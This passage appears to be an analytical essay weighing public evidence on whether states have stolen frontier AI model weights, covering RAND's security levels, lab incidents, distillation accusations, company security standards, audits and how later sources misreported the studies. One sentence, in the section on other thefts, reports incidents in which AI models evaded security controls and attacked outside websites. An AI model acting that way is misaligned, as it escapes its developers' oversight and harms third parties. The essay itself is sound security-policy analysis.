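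One book they criticized was *Cyber War*, by the former White House official Richard Clarke. Clarke had pointed to the attacks that flooded Estonian and Georgian websites with traffic in 2007 and 2008. Brito and Watkins agreed that those attacks were serious, but saw nothing connecting them to the blackouts and fires that Clarke went on to describe. They also wrote that "we cannot accept the word of government officials" with classified access as the only evidence of a threat's existence or size. The title of a press article about their paper, *Are we talking "cyber war" like the Bush admin talked WMDs?*, refers to the best-known precedent, the weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

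The word "only" matters in applying this standard to the 2024 reports. RAND mostly meets the standard, because readers who disregard its interviews with officials can still find public cases for most of the attack vectors. It does less well on the most capable attackers, where it asks readers to assume that states have unpublished methods. Edouard Harris's claim in The Washington Times that theft is routine does not meet the standard.

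However, the standard would have led a careful citizen in 1951 to dismiss a true rumour about Hall. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post written in reply to Brito and Watkins, called their conclusions incorrect. Evidence since 2011 has supported both sides. The Snowden documents confirmed officials' hints about large numbers of secret operations, but did not show that the predicted catastrophes were likely. Ablon and Bogart later quantified one part of the secrecy, and people in the trade disputed their figures.

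Letting people with clearances check the evidence on everyone else's behalf is a partial remedy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), for example, attached a classified annex to its report on Chinese AI models. RAND's description of its method includes no comparable step. RAND could have asked someone with access to official records whether the unpublished attacks took place, and published only the answer.

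### How much silence is worth

In Gladstone's story, which reached readers at third or fourth hand, a security official reasoned that nothing had been stolen from the lab because no Chinese model as good as its own had appeared. The Harris brothers replied that thieves would not show off what they had taken. Both arguments are partly right, and an example with invented numbers makes it easier to see how far each one holds.

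Suppose states have stolen model weights from 50 of 100 labs, and one theft in five becomes public. The public then hears of 10 thefts. Of the 90 labs with no reported theft, 40 have lost their weights, so the absence of a report lowers the probability of theft at a lab from 50% to about 44%. If four thefts in five became public, only 10 of the 60 labs with no reported theft would have lost their weights, and the probability would fall to about 17%.

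If *p* is the probability of theft before considering the absence of publicly known thefts, and *q* is the chance that a theft would have become public, the probability afterwards is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). The table applies this formula to three values of *p*.

| Probability of theft before considering the silence | Theft becomes public 1 time in 5 | 1 time in 2 | 4 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
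| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% |

The official was in effect assuming that *q* was very high and that a theft would become public in a specific way, through the thief releasing a product that matched the original. Gladstone's reply, that thieves would hide it, implies that *q* is close to zero. If thieves hid their work perfectly, the absence of known thefts would not change the probability that one had happened. The reply is a good answer to someone who thinks this absence proves that the labs are safe, but it gives no reason to believe that a theft has happened.

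The value of *q* depends on whether the lab notices the theft, whether it tells anyone, and whether the news gets out. If labs noticed two thirds of thefts and reported three fifths of those, and half of the reported thefts became public, *q* would be one in five. For *q* to reach four in five, each step would have to work about 93% of the time, which seems optimistic. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that when governments are the victims the details often stay classified, and that private companies "often try to downplay the effect". In April 2026 senators were still asking AI companies whether they had policies to notify the government of security threats, according to Sen. Banks's office (2026). Agencies can also learn of a theft by spying on the thief, but that would raise *q* only if they published what they knew.

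The absence of known thefts is much stronger evidence against the claim that theft is routine. If states had stolen weights ten times, and each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, all ten would stay hidden only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the 10th power). Someone who had thought ten thefts and no thefts equally likely should then put the chance of ten at about 10%. This assumes that the thefts are independent, but they would not be, because a state that hides one theft well will probably hide the next. Still, if states are routinely stealing weights, a very low *q* is about the only available explanation for why no case has become public.

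The official's argument has also become weaker over time. The House Homeland Security Committee credits Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, with "near-frontier performance". By the official's logic, a strong Chinese model would suggest theft, but Chinese companies could also have reached that performance through their own research or by training on the answers of American models. The published weights might even be slight evidence against theft, because an American lab can compare them with its own, which would make releasing a stolen model a considerable risk.

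### What officials have said about weights

Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, presented the US intelligence agencies' latest annual threat assessment to the Senate in March alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". The year before, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*, they said that Beijing wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030 and could compromise American infrastructure through cyber attacks.

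These judgements about ambition and general hacking ability would be just as true if China had never taken a model. RAND similarly cited the 2023 assessment's estimate that several foreign agencies could penetrate American critical infrastructure. That estimate supports the claim that states could steal weights, by analogy with power and water companies. An unclassified assessment also leaves out anything that would expose a source, so it is unlikely to be the first to report a stolen model.

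American officials have been more specific about distillation (training one model on another's answers). In an April 2026 memo, reported in The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy the abilities of American models. In September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on a large scale. The Chinese embassy rejected the charge, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Distilling a model requires only customer accounts, not access to its weights.

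The 2026 accusations support the claim that Chinese companies have imitated American models by querying them, but they provide little evidence about whether a state could break into a lab. Someone using RAND's terms could nevertheless describe them as official confirmation that China steals weights, because RAND defined the scope of its study as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and included distillation among its 38 attack vectors.

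When officials and witnesses have discussed theft of the weights themselves, they have tended to talk about the future. A 2026 congressional letter published by Rep. Latta's office discussed reports that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, through a supplier. The letter described this as "not model-weight theft" and predicted that China and other adversaries "will almost certainly try" to obtain or steal comparable systems. In a House hearing exchange published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said that the United States could not protect its weights "if the CCP decides to steal them", which leaves open whether anyone has tried.

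The agencies were evidently willing to accuse Chinese companies by name in September 2026, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. If they had proof of stolen weights, they had a strong political reason to mention it, so the fact that they accused the companies of distillation instead is mild evidence that they had no such proof. But a lab can detect distillation in its own customer records, so officials can publicise it without endangering a source. They might know about stolen weights only because they were watching the thief, and announcing the theft would reveal the surveillance. A similar worry probably helped keep Hall from being prosecuted.

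## What incidents, company statements and audits show

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. At the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to obtain their weights. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reported that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, but she did not list them. She may have meant the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, in which no state is known to have taken part.

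In November, the House Homeland Security Committee published a report on Chinese models, which concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee had a strong reason to publicise a Chinese theft, but it did not mention stolen weights in any of its five headline findings. The report's classified annex may contain more.

The public record says much more about how well the labs guard everything else.

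### Break-ins and leaks

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the company's technology from an employee discussion forum. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the weights were apparently not at risk. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A spokeswoman later acknowledged the incident and said the company had dealt with it.

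If the executives were right about the culprit, this is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was easy to break into in early 2023, because one person without a state's help gained access to a great deal of research discussion. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which the company kept elsewhere. The break-in also happened while Gladstone was working on its plan, so any contacts it had at OpenAI may have had this incident in mind when they criticised their employer's security. The break-in did not become public for about fifteen months, which shows that a lab can keep such an incident secret for that long.

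Anthropic had several lapses in the spring of 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published online that year, lists three of them. The table lists these with the 2023 break-in and a criminal case at OpenAI that became public in October 2026.

| Incident | Who was responsible | What they reached | Were weights at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages, early 2023 | A hacker whom OpenAI took to be a private individual | Staff discussions of the company's technology | Apparently not |
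| Anthropic's content management system, March 2026 | Anthropic, which had misconfigured it | Information about the Mythos Preview model, which became public early | Very unlikely. Such systems hold web pages and drafts |
| Source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding application, March 2026 | Anthropic, by mistake | The application's code | No. The application sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers |
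| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An unauthorised group, through access given to a contractor | Use of the model | Not directly. The group could query the model but had no copy of it |
| An executive conference room at OpenAI, September 2026 | An OpenAI engineer, according to prosecutors | Recordings of meetings | The published allegations concern conversations and a document |

The Mythos incident is the most serious of the three at Anthropic. The group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic launched a limited release meant only for selected organisations. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues had listed suppliers with access to information among their attack vectors, and this incident roughly fits that description. But the group did not steal the weights, as members of Congress pointed out.

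*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the lapses demonstrate "a low baseline security posture". This is partly fair, since a company that misconfigures one system may well have misconfigured others, and three mistakes in two months look like more than bad luck. But Anthropic had little reason to guard a website's drafts as carefully as its weights. RAND's security levels describe how well a particular system resists theft, so a company could carelessly leak a blog post and still keep its weights at SL3.

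### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

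Prosecutors later told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many involved "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his family used to leave for Saudi Arabia in October.

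He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting conversations, but not with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported that the judge doubted whether he should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

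US officials' public statements went further than the charges. The US attorney spoke of prosecuting "those who seek to steal our technology", and the director of national intelligence spoke of foreign threats. Contact with his own government's officials is not unusual for a citizen working abroad, and it does not show that anyone in Riyadh asked for the recordings or received them. If prosecutors do prove such a link, this would be the closest thing in the public record to a state's agent inside a frontier lab, though he allegedly took know-how, not model weights. The case is also a reminder that China, the main subject of the 2024 warnings, is not the only government with an interest in these companies.

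The case is mixed evidence about how porous security is. OpenAI found the device quickly, within about two days. But if there are recordings from throughout September, he had been recording by some other means for weeks before anyone noticed. The complaint calls the device "Recording Device 1", which suggests there was at least one more.

### Other thefts and attempts

Google's threat intelligence group reported in September that extortion gangs had stolen proprietary models, prompts and source code from companies in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), the victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. Many such companies own small models built for one task, which they probably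 guard much as they guard their other files. The thefts show that models are now worth money to criminals, but not that a gang could steal the weights of a leading lab.

Google also described a criminal group, UNC6780, that tampers with open-source packages on a large scale and steals and sells login details for AI tools. This fits the judgement of RAND's experts, who had scored criminal syndicates 4 out of 5 for tampering with code that a victim builds into its own software. However, Google's account leaves out failed attempts.

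As for states, Google observed a Chinese group targeting proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites research by the security company Proofpoint that a group aligned with China has also been phishing AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems.

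The best-documented method is distillation, which copies a model through its outputs. American agencies have accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic has reported millions of queries from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) describes incidents in the summer of 2026 in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. These incidents are separate from state theft of weights, because a company's failure to contain its model does not mean that a state has obtained the weights.

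### What the companies claim to withstand

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the labs about which attackers it expects to stop. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard when it released Claude Opus 4. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic's levels prescribe protections according to how dangerous a model is, while RAND's describe how strong the protections are.

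Under the version of Anthropic's policy then in force, the standard covered attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover state-sponsored groups that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with a new chain of attacks or by compromising an insider. It also excluded non-state groups with comparable resources, of which Anthropic counted about ten. Shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

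So Anthropic did not claim in 2025 to be able to stop a state that had decided to steal its weights. This is stronger evidence for the warnings than an anonymous interview, because the company was describing its own defences and had no motive to understate them. Its standard also compares less well with RAND's SL3 than the matching numbers suggest. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, but Anthropic's claim left out the employees best placed to copy a model.

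A company's security may be better than it has promised. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a control that allows only approved programs to run, which RAND lists for SL4. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave the network. RAND's SL4 requires such limits in hardware, but Anthropic enforces them in the network, so a thief who controlled the network equipment might be able to lift them. Both measures guard against the theft of a very large file. This is the company's own account of its defences, though labs rarely publish this much detail.

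The other labs have promised less. According to Nevo's 2025 essay on SL5, Google DeepMind planned to bring security up to SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. OpenAI, the essay found, had not committed to any concrete security measure for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's policy does require additional safeguards during development for models at its highest danger level, "Critical", whether or not it releases them, but the details are vague or missing.

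Nevo concludes that the companies "do not currently plan to robustly secure their systems", which is a reasonable reading of the documents. The documents don't show how well the companies protect the weights today, since a lab could hold its models at SL3 while promising only SL2, to leave itself room or to avoid advertising its defences. Still, weak published commitments give outsiders no reason to assume strong protection.

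### Where the estimates of SL2 to SL3 come from

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a write-up of a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) estimated that most labs' security was somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. He called the estimate "my informed guess" and said the level might vary quite a bit between companies.

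If the guess is right, it matters because Ladish described SL3 as protection against groups like Lapsus$, a loose collection of young hackers who stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022. They got into Nvidia by tricking people, without needing zero-days. A lab below SL3 might fail to stop a similar group, and would then fit the 2024 description of labs as easy to break into.

But the evidence behind it is thin. Ladish had left Anthropic more than a year before the talk, and says in a note that his comments about the company reflect an outsider's understanding. He also spoke before RAND published its final report. The interim version ran to about ten pages, so the audience could not have compared any lab with the finished benchmarks, and Ladish did not try to go through them. He presented the views as his own, but they are not independent of RAND's, because he had talked to two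 of the RAND authors, Nevo and Lahav, and said this had influenced his thinking a lot.

His most useful evidence is the growth of Anthropic's security team, which in 2022 consisted of him and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 it had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, with plans to double. Staff numbers don't measure defences, but two part-timers could not have run the insider threat programme and two independent layers of security in the SL3 benchmark. So the labs were probably changing quickly, and an estimate from February 2024 is a poor guide to their security in December 2026.

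An automatically generated summary posted beneath the talk turned the guess into the statement that "Most AI labs are only at Security Level 2-3".

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a newer and slightly higher estimate, "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but cites no source for it and makes no comparison with the benchmark. It then describes lapses at Anthropic, which would be odd evidence for SL3, since a careless company could be well below that level and the lapses did not involve the systems that hold the weights. The two SL4 measures in Anthropic's risk report are better evidence, but they concern one company, and a system with a few strong controls does not reach a level if it lacks others that the level requires. No outside party has published a full comparison of a frontier lab's defences with RAND's benchmark.

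| Source | Level or attackers | What kind of statement it is | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Most non-state attackers and untargeted state programmes. Not states that target the company, nor some insiders | A company's standard for itself | Its own assessment |
| Google DeepMind's plan, as described by Nevo | SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties | A company's promise about future models | A published policy |
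| Ladish, February 2024 | Between SL2 and SL3 for most labs | An outsider's estimate | Work at Anthropic up to 2022, conversations with RAND's authors |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | About SL3 | An outsider's estimate | Not stated |

All four statements put the labs below SL4, the level meant to stop a fairly routine operation by a leading state. Their agreement is some evidence that this is true, since the companies themselves are among those saying it. It helps much less in judging whether the labs are at SL2 or SL3, which matters most for the claim that they are easy to break into. A lab at SL3 could probably keep out everyone except governments, while a lab at SL2 would be vulnerable to a capable gang.

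Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, has gone further than any of these estimates. He told a podcast host that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no incident or suspect. He may be reasoning from the companies' value, their thousands of employees and China's wide recruitment, which would make 90% plausible even if he had seen nothing himself. His account of the labs' staff vetting, which he calls minimal, is better evidence because he went through it twice. Even if he is right about the spies, they may work in departments such as sales, without access to the weights.

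### What RAND and Nevo added in 2025

RAND followed its 2024 study with one on how to get companies to adopt better security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity about the obstacles to better security at the labs.

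They found that such systems need an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps. They sketched three regimes for AI. In the first, the government would set standards for all developers of high-risk models. In the second, only companies that wanted federal business would have to comply. In the third, an industry body would certify its members. They compared these with a fourth option, voluntary cooperation between government and industry.

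Mitch and colleagues' findings about other industries are a guide to what might work for AI, but they provide little evidence about the labs' defences. Their summary notes that some companies had made voluntary commitments, and that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise questions about whether self-regulation is adequate. It doesn't place any lab on RAND's scale. Citing the study as a second RAND finding that labs are insecure overstates it.

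It is also not an independent check on the 2024 study. Bradley co-wrote both, Bar-On contributed technical expertise throughout, and Nevo advised on scope and method. Its funding note names a donor, which the 2024 note did not: Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing risks from advanced AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over findings.

Nevo's essay of the same year proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible. Its strongest factual claim is that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. This repeats the 2024 judgement about capability, with an emphasis on buildings. Nevo wants the government to start with small pilot sites that would run models without training them, and then build full data centres for tens of billions of dollars.

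He gives two reasons to expect companies to spend too little. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Ladish made the same argument in his talk, guessing that full protection would cost about a third of a lab's budget. The economic reasoning is sound and probably explains some of the weak commitments. But it only predicts underinvestment in general, and judging the size of the shortfall would require actual spending figures or test results.

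### Audits and official questions

In April 2026 a group of senators asked AI companies for much of this information. The letter published by Sen. Banks's office asks whether the company believes it can "robustly secure model weights" from Chinese attackers, and how many people have privileged access to the weights. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the letter to Amazon also asked how it vets staff and monitors those with privileged access. Honest answers would be better evidence of how porous the companies' security is than any of the outside estimates. Khanna's letters in September asked about attempted thefts.

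The senators also wanted to know how many Chinese nationals had access to the weights. This is a crude measure of risk, because it would not have counted the engineer at OpenAI or an American in debt.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold common commercial certifications such as SOC 2, for which an outside auditor checks that a company operates the controls it describes. Business customers ask for these certifications as reassurance that their data is protected. The auditors do not try to break in as a foreign intelligence service would.

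The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in the 2026 edition, seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, research and reporting, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. They graded 37 indicators of safety in general, so the grades don't show whether a company's weights are safe from theft. The grades are even less relevant for companies such as Mistral, which publish the weights of many of their models.

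More audits are planned. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In Illinois, outside audits of frontier developers are due from 2028.

Whether either will cover theft by states depends on what the auditors have to check. The term "internal controls" could include the protection of weights but doesn't require it. If the auditors measure companies against their own policies, which is the easiest arrangement to agree on, a lab whose policy excludes targeted state attacks could follow that policy and pass without anyone examining its defences against them.

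The proposals from 2025 are more demanding. In the government-run regime Mitch and colleagues outlined, the standards would include protection against states, inspectors would visit in person, and the government would run its own penetration tests. They rated this option "high" for security and voluntary cooperation "low", and the White House accord looks much more like voluntary cooperation. Nevo suggests having the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA stage attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and the login credentials of real insiders. Such tests would come closer than any score or interview to showing whether a state could take the weights, and the companies would have to fix the weaknesses found in them. The public would probably not see the results, since a list of a lab's weaknesses is useful to thieves.

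## How later documents cited the reports

No outsider has published a full test of a frontier lab's defences, so later writers have mostly relied on the 2024 reports and on one another. How much support a claim gains from being repeated depends on whether the later writers added evidence of their own and how faithfully they copied the original.

### Gladstone's plan and the State Department

Gladstone, a four-person firm, wrote its plan "for review by" the State Department, and on the first page Harris and colleagues took responsibility for the contents. TweakTown, a technology news site, correctly described the plan in its opening sentence as "commissioned by" the department, but two paragraphs later called it "The US State Department report". TweakTown also wrote that the report "involved more than 200 experts", while Harris and colleagues had claimed only to have spoken with over two hundred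 "stakeholders". Together, these small changes make the plan sound like a government study by 200 specialists.

Other outlets attributed the report more carefully. Fox Business' headline, *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, identified the funder without suggesting that the government had written the report, and the article credited Gladstone. VentureBeat likewise wrote that the department had commissioned the plan and Gladstone had compiled it.

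Gladstone may have encouraged the confusion. The beSpacific blog post *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces promotional text, apparently Gladstone's own, for a "first-of-its-kind, government-wide Action Plan". Gladstone presumably meant a plan for the whole government to carry out, but a hurried reader could think the government had already adopted it.

Neither TweakTown nor Fox Business mentioned the theft of models. They reported the warnings about extinction and the proposed limits on computing power, so the State Department's connection to the report mostly lent credibility to those.

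### Ratings that RAND never gave

Nevo and colleagues did not rate any lab, but estimates on their scale have circulated since early 2024. The automatic summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* presents Jeffrey Ladish's guess of SL2 to SL3 as fact, and does the same with his view of what labs need. Ladish said "I think" they had to reach SL5, because the strongest states would probably make the top AI companies a priority, but in the summary SL5 "is needed".

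*Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes RAND's definitions accurately in its notes but gives no source for its own rating of about SL3. It does not attribute the rating to RAND, but a reader could easily assume the rating is RAND's, because RAND's name appears beside the number and RAND's definition is in the footnote.

Dean (2025) was more open about where his ratings came from in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights in December 2024 and thought that established companies like Google might be at level 3. He assumed that around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily work, which would make insiders hard to stop. Much of his argument would no longer hold if the true number were 50.

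Dean also changed the scale and said so. RAND's lower levels describe a system that can "likely" stop the corresponding attackers. Dean requires a 95% chance of stopping them from taking the weights in under two months. The 95% threshold makes his levels harder to reach than RAND's, but the two-month limit makes the top ones easier because RAND's strongest attackers have several years. His level 2 is therefore not quite RAND's SL2, and citing it as a RAND rating would misstate both who made the rating and which scale it uses.

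### What "currently not possible" became

According to RAND (2024), "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." None of the later documents examined here exaggerates this into a claim that any state can take any model. Ladish came closest, saying that advanced state actors can compromise "almost any target", but he meant targets in general and added that the expense forces states to choose among them.

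Ladish understated how much SL4 protects against. He described it as protection against the "less-good state actors", or against a state for which the company is number 400 on a list of priorities. RAND's SL4 is stronger, since it should stop most standard operations even by the top cyber nations. An audience that accepts his description is likely to conclude that nothing short of SL5 is worth having.

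The title of the podcast by Rodriguez and Keiran Harris (not one of the Harris brothers at Gladstone) introduced a different error by describing its subject as "who's trying to steal frontier AI models". Nevo's study covers who could steal them and how, but it doesn't report that any state has tried.

RAND has since become less cautious about SL5 itself. In 2024 it defined SL5 as a system that someone could plausibly claim would thwart "most" top-priority operations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities "designed to protect trained AI models against the most-advanced nation-state adversaries". This wording drops the qualifiers "most" and "plausibly", which is fair for a design goal. The facilities would only run finished models, which is easier to isolate than training and research. The design adds to the 2024 judgement by proposing in detail how to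 do what RAND had called impossible for the time being, but nobody can know whether it works until someone builds it and attacks it.

### From a scale to a target

RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wrote that the right security level depends on what a model can do and whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere, and acknowledged a debate about whether some models need securing at all. However, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an Institute for Security and Technology web page about a project to make SL5 achievable, described the benchmarks as "five security levels that frontier AI organizations should look to achieve".

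RAND is partly responsible for that reading, because it listed urgent priorities and called for investment "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to spend. But it did not tell every lab to reach SL5. The task force's own mission, which is to create the "optionality" for labs to reach SL5, is more cautious than its description of RAND. Nevo uses the same word in the same sense in his 2025 essay. He wants the government to develop the tools now and deploy them if protecting a model from the strongest states becomes strategically important.

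RAND tried to guard against misreading in its later studies. In its 2025 study of governance, it warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, it called its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

The table sets eight of the later statements beside the originals.

| Later source | What it says | Original | Accurate? |
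|---|---|---|---|
| TweakTown | "The US State Department report" | The authors' views "do not reflect the views" of the department | No |
| Fox Business | A "US-funded report", issued by Gladstone | The same notice | Yes |
| VentureBeat | "Commissioned by" the department, compiled by Gladstone | The same notice | Yes |
| Automatic summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Most labs "are only at Security Level 2-3" | Ladish: "my informed guess". RAND rated no lab | No |
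| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Labs are "broadly equivalent" to SL3 | RAND rated no lab | Partly. The definitions are right, but the rating has no source |
| Dean | OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 2 for weights | RAND rated no lab | Yes. He presents the rating and the altered scale as his own |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Levels that labs "should look to achieve" | "Neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" | No |
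| Nevo | SL5 as an option, "if it becomes strategically important" | The right level depends on the model | Yes |

Four of the eight are accurate, three are not, and one is mixed. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the proportion can't be extended to everything written about the reports. The three errors come from a news site, an automatic summary and a project that exists to promote SL5. A reader could have found each mistake by opening the original.

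### Company policies and a bill in Congress

Companies have used RAND's scale much as RAND intended, by tying levels of protection to how dangerous a model is. The clearest example is Google DeepMind's plan to apply SL2 to models that could help cause mass casualties. An earlier version of its framework described the first tier above ordinary practice as roughly RAND's SL3, which suggests that Google then put its own ordinary practice below SL3.

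The agreement between RAND and the companies is weak evidence that the scale is right, because each borrowed from the other. Before the companies adopted RAND's levels, RAND cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 safety policies and wrote that its levels "align with existing voluntary policies". Adopting the scale also provides no evidence about a company's defences until the company says which level it has reached.

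Members of Congress were more cautious than most of the advocates. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, which four U.S. House members introduced in June 2025, would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft. The NSA would have to identify "the levels of security, if any" that would require substantial government involvement, though a separate clause specifies that this does not authorise any regulation. The bill does not claim that theft has occurred or that labs are weak, and it does not name China. However, its broad definition of theft includes "exploitation of public interfaces", so distilling a model through the ordinary service that customers use could count.

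The headline of Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* continues "amid Chinese threats", which probably reflects the sponsors' concerns, since two of them led the House committee on China at the time. The article misreports the bill. The bill asks the NSA to identify information that would help a thief, including core insights about training AI systems and "the inferences made by such systems". Fox News reported that the NSA must develop "core insights" into training "to identify potential interferences".

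Two senators introduced a companion bill, FedScoop reported. It had not become law by 11 February 2026, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*).

If it passes, the House version could produce new evidence, because the NSA would visit AI facilities as well as interview experts, and neither RAND nor Gladstone reports having inspected a lab. But the NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect AI models from states. The bill names no centre, but RAND runs several and fits the description. If the NSA's playbook relied heavily on RAND's 2024 study, readers could easily mistake it for official confirmation of the study.

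### The same people in several documents

Few specialists study the theft of model weights, and many of them know one another. Nevo led the 2024 study and worked on both of RAND's later studies of lab security. He also wrote the 2025 essay and gave the podcast interview. He and Dan Lahav were sources for SecurityWeek's coverage of the study, which used the study's metaphor, calling weights the new corporate "crown jewels".

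A late 2023 VentureBeat article quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic alongside Nevo and Lahav. Clinton said he spent almost half his time protecting the weights file. The lab and the research institute may not have reached the same conclusion independently, because RAND thanked Clinton in 2024 for contributing to the study. It also thanked Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, then heads of security at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud.

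Ladish belongs to the same circle and had discussed the subject with Nevo and Lahav. In 2022 he and Lennart Heim, whom RAND thanked for help with the 2024 study, wrote an online post about security problems. Nevo told VentureBeat that "we are not on track to protecting these weights sufficiently", and within a few months Ladish gave a talk whose title was nearly the same phrase. RAND also thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2025 governance study.

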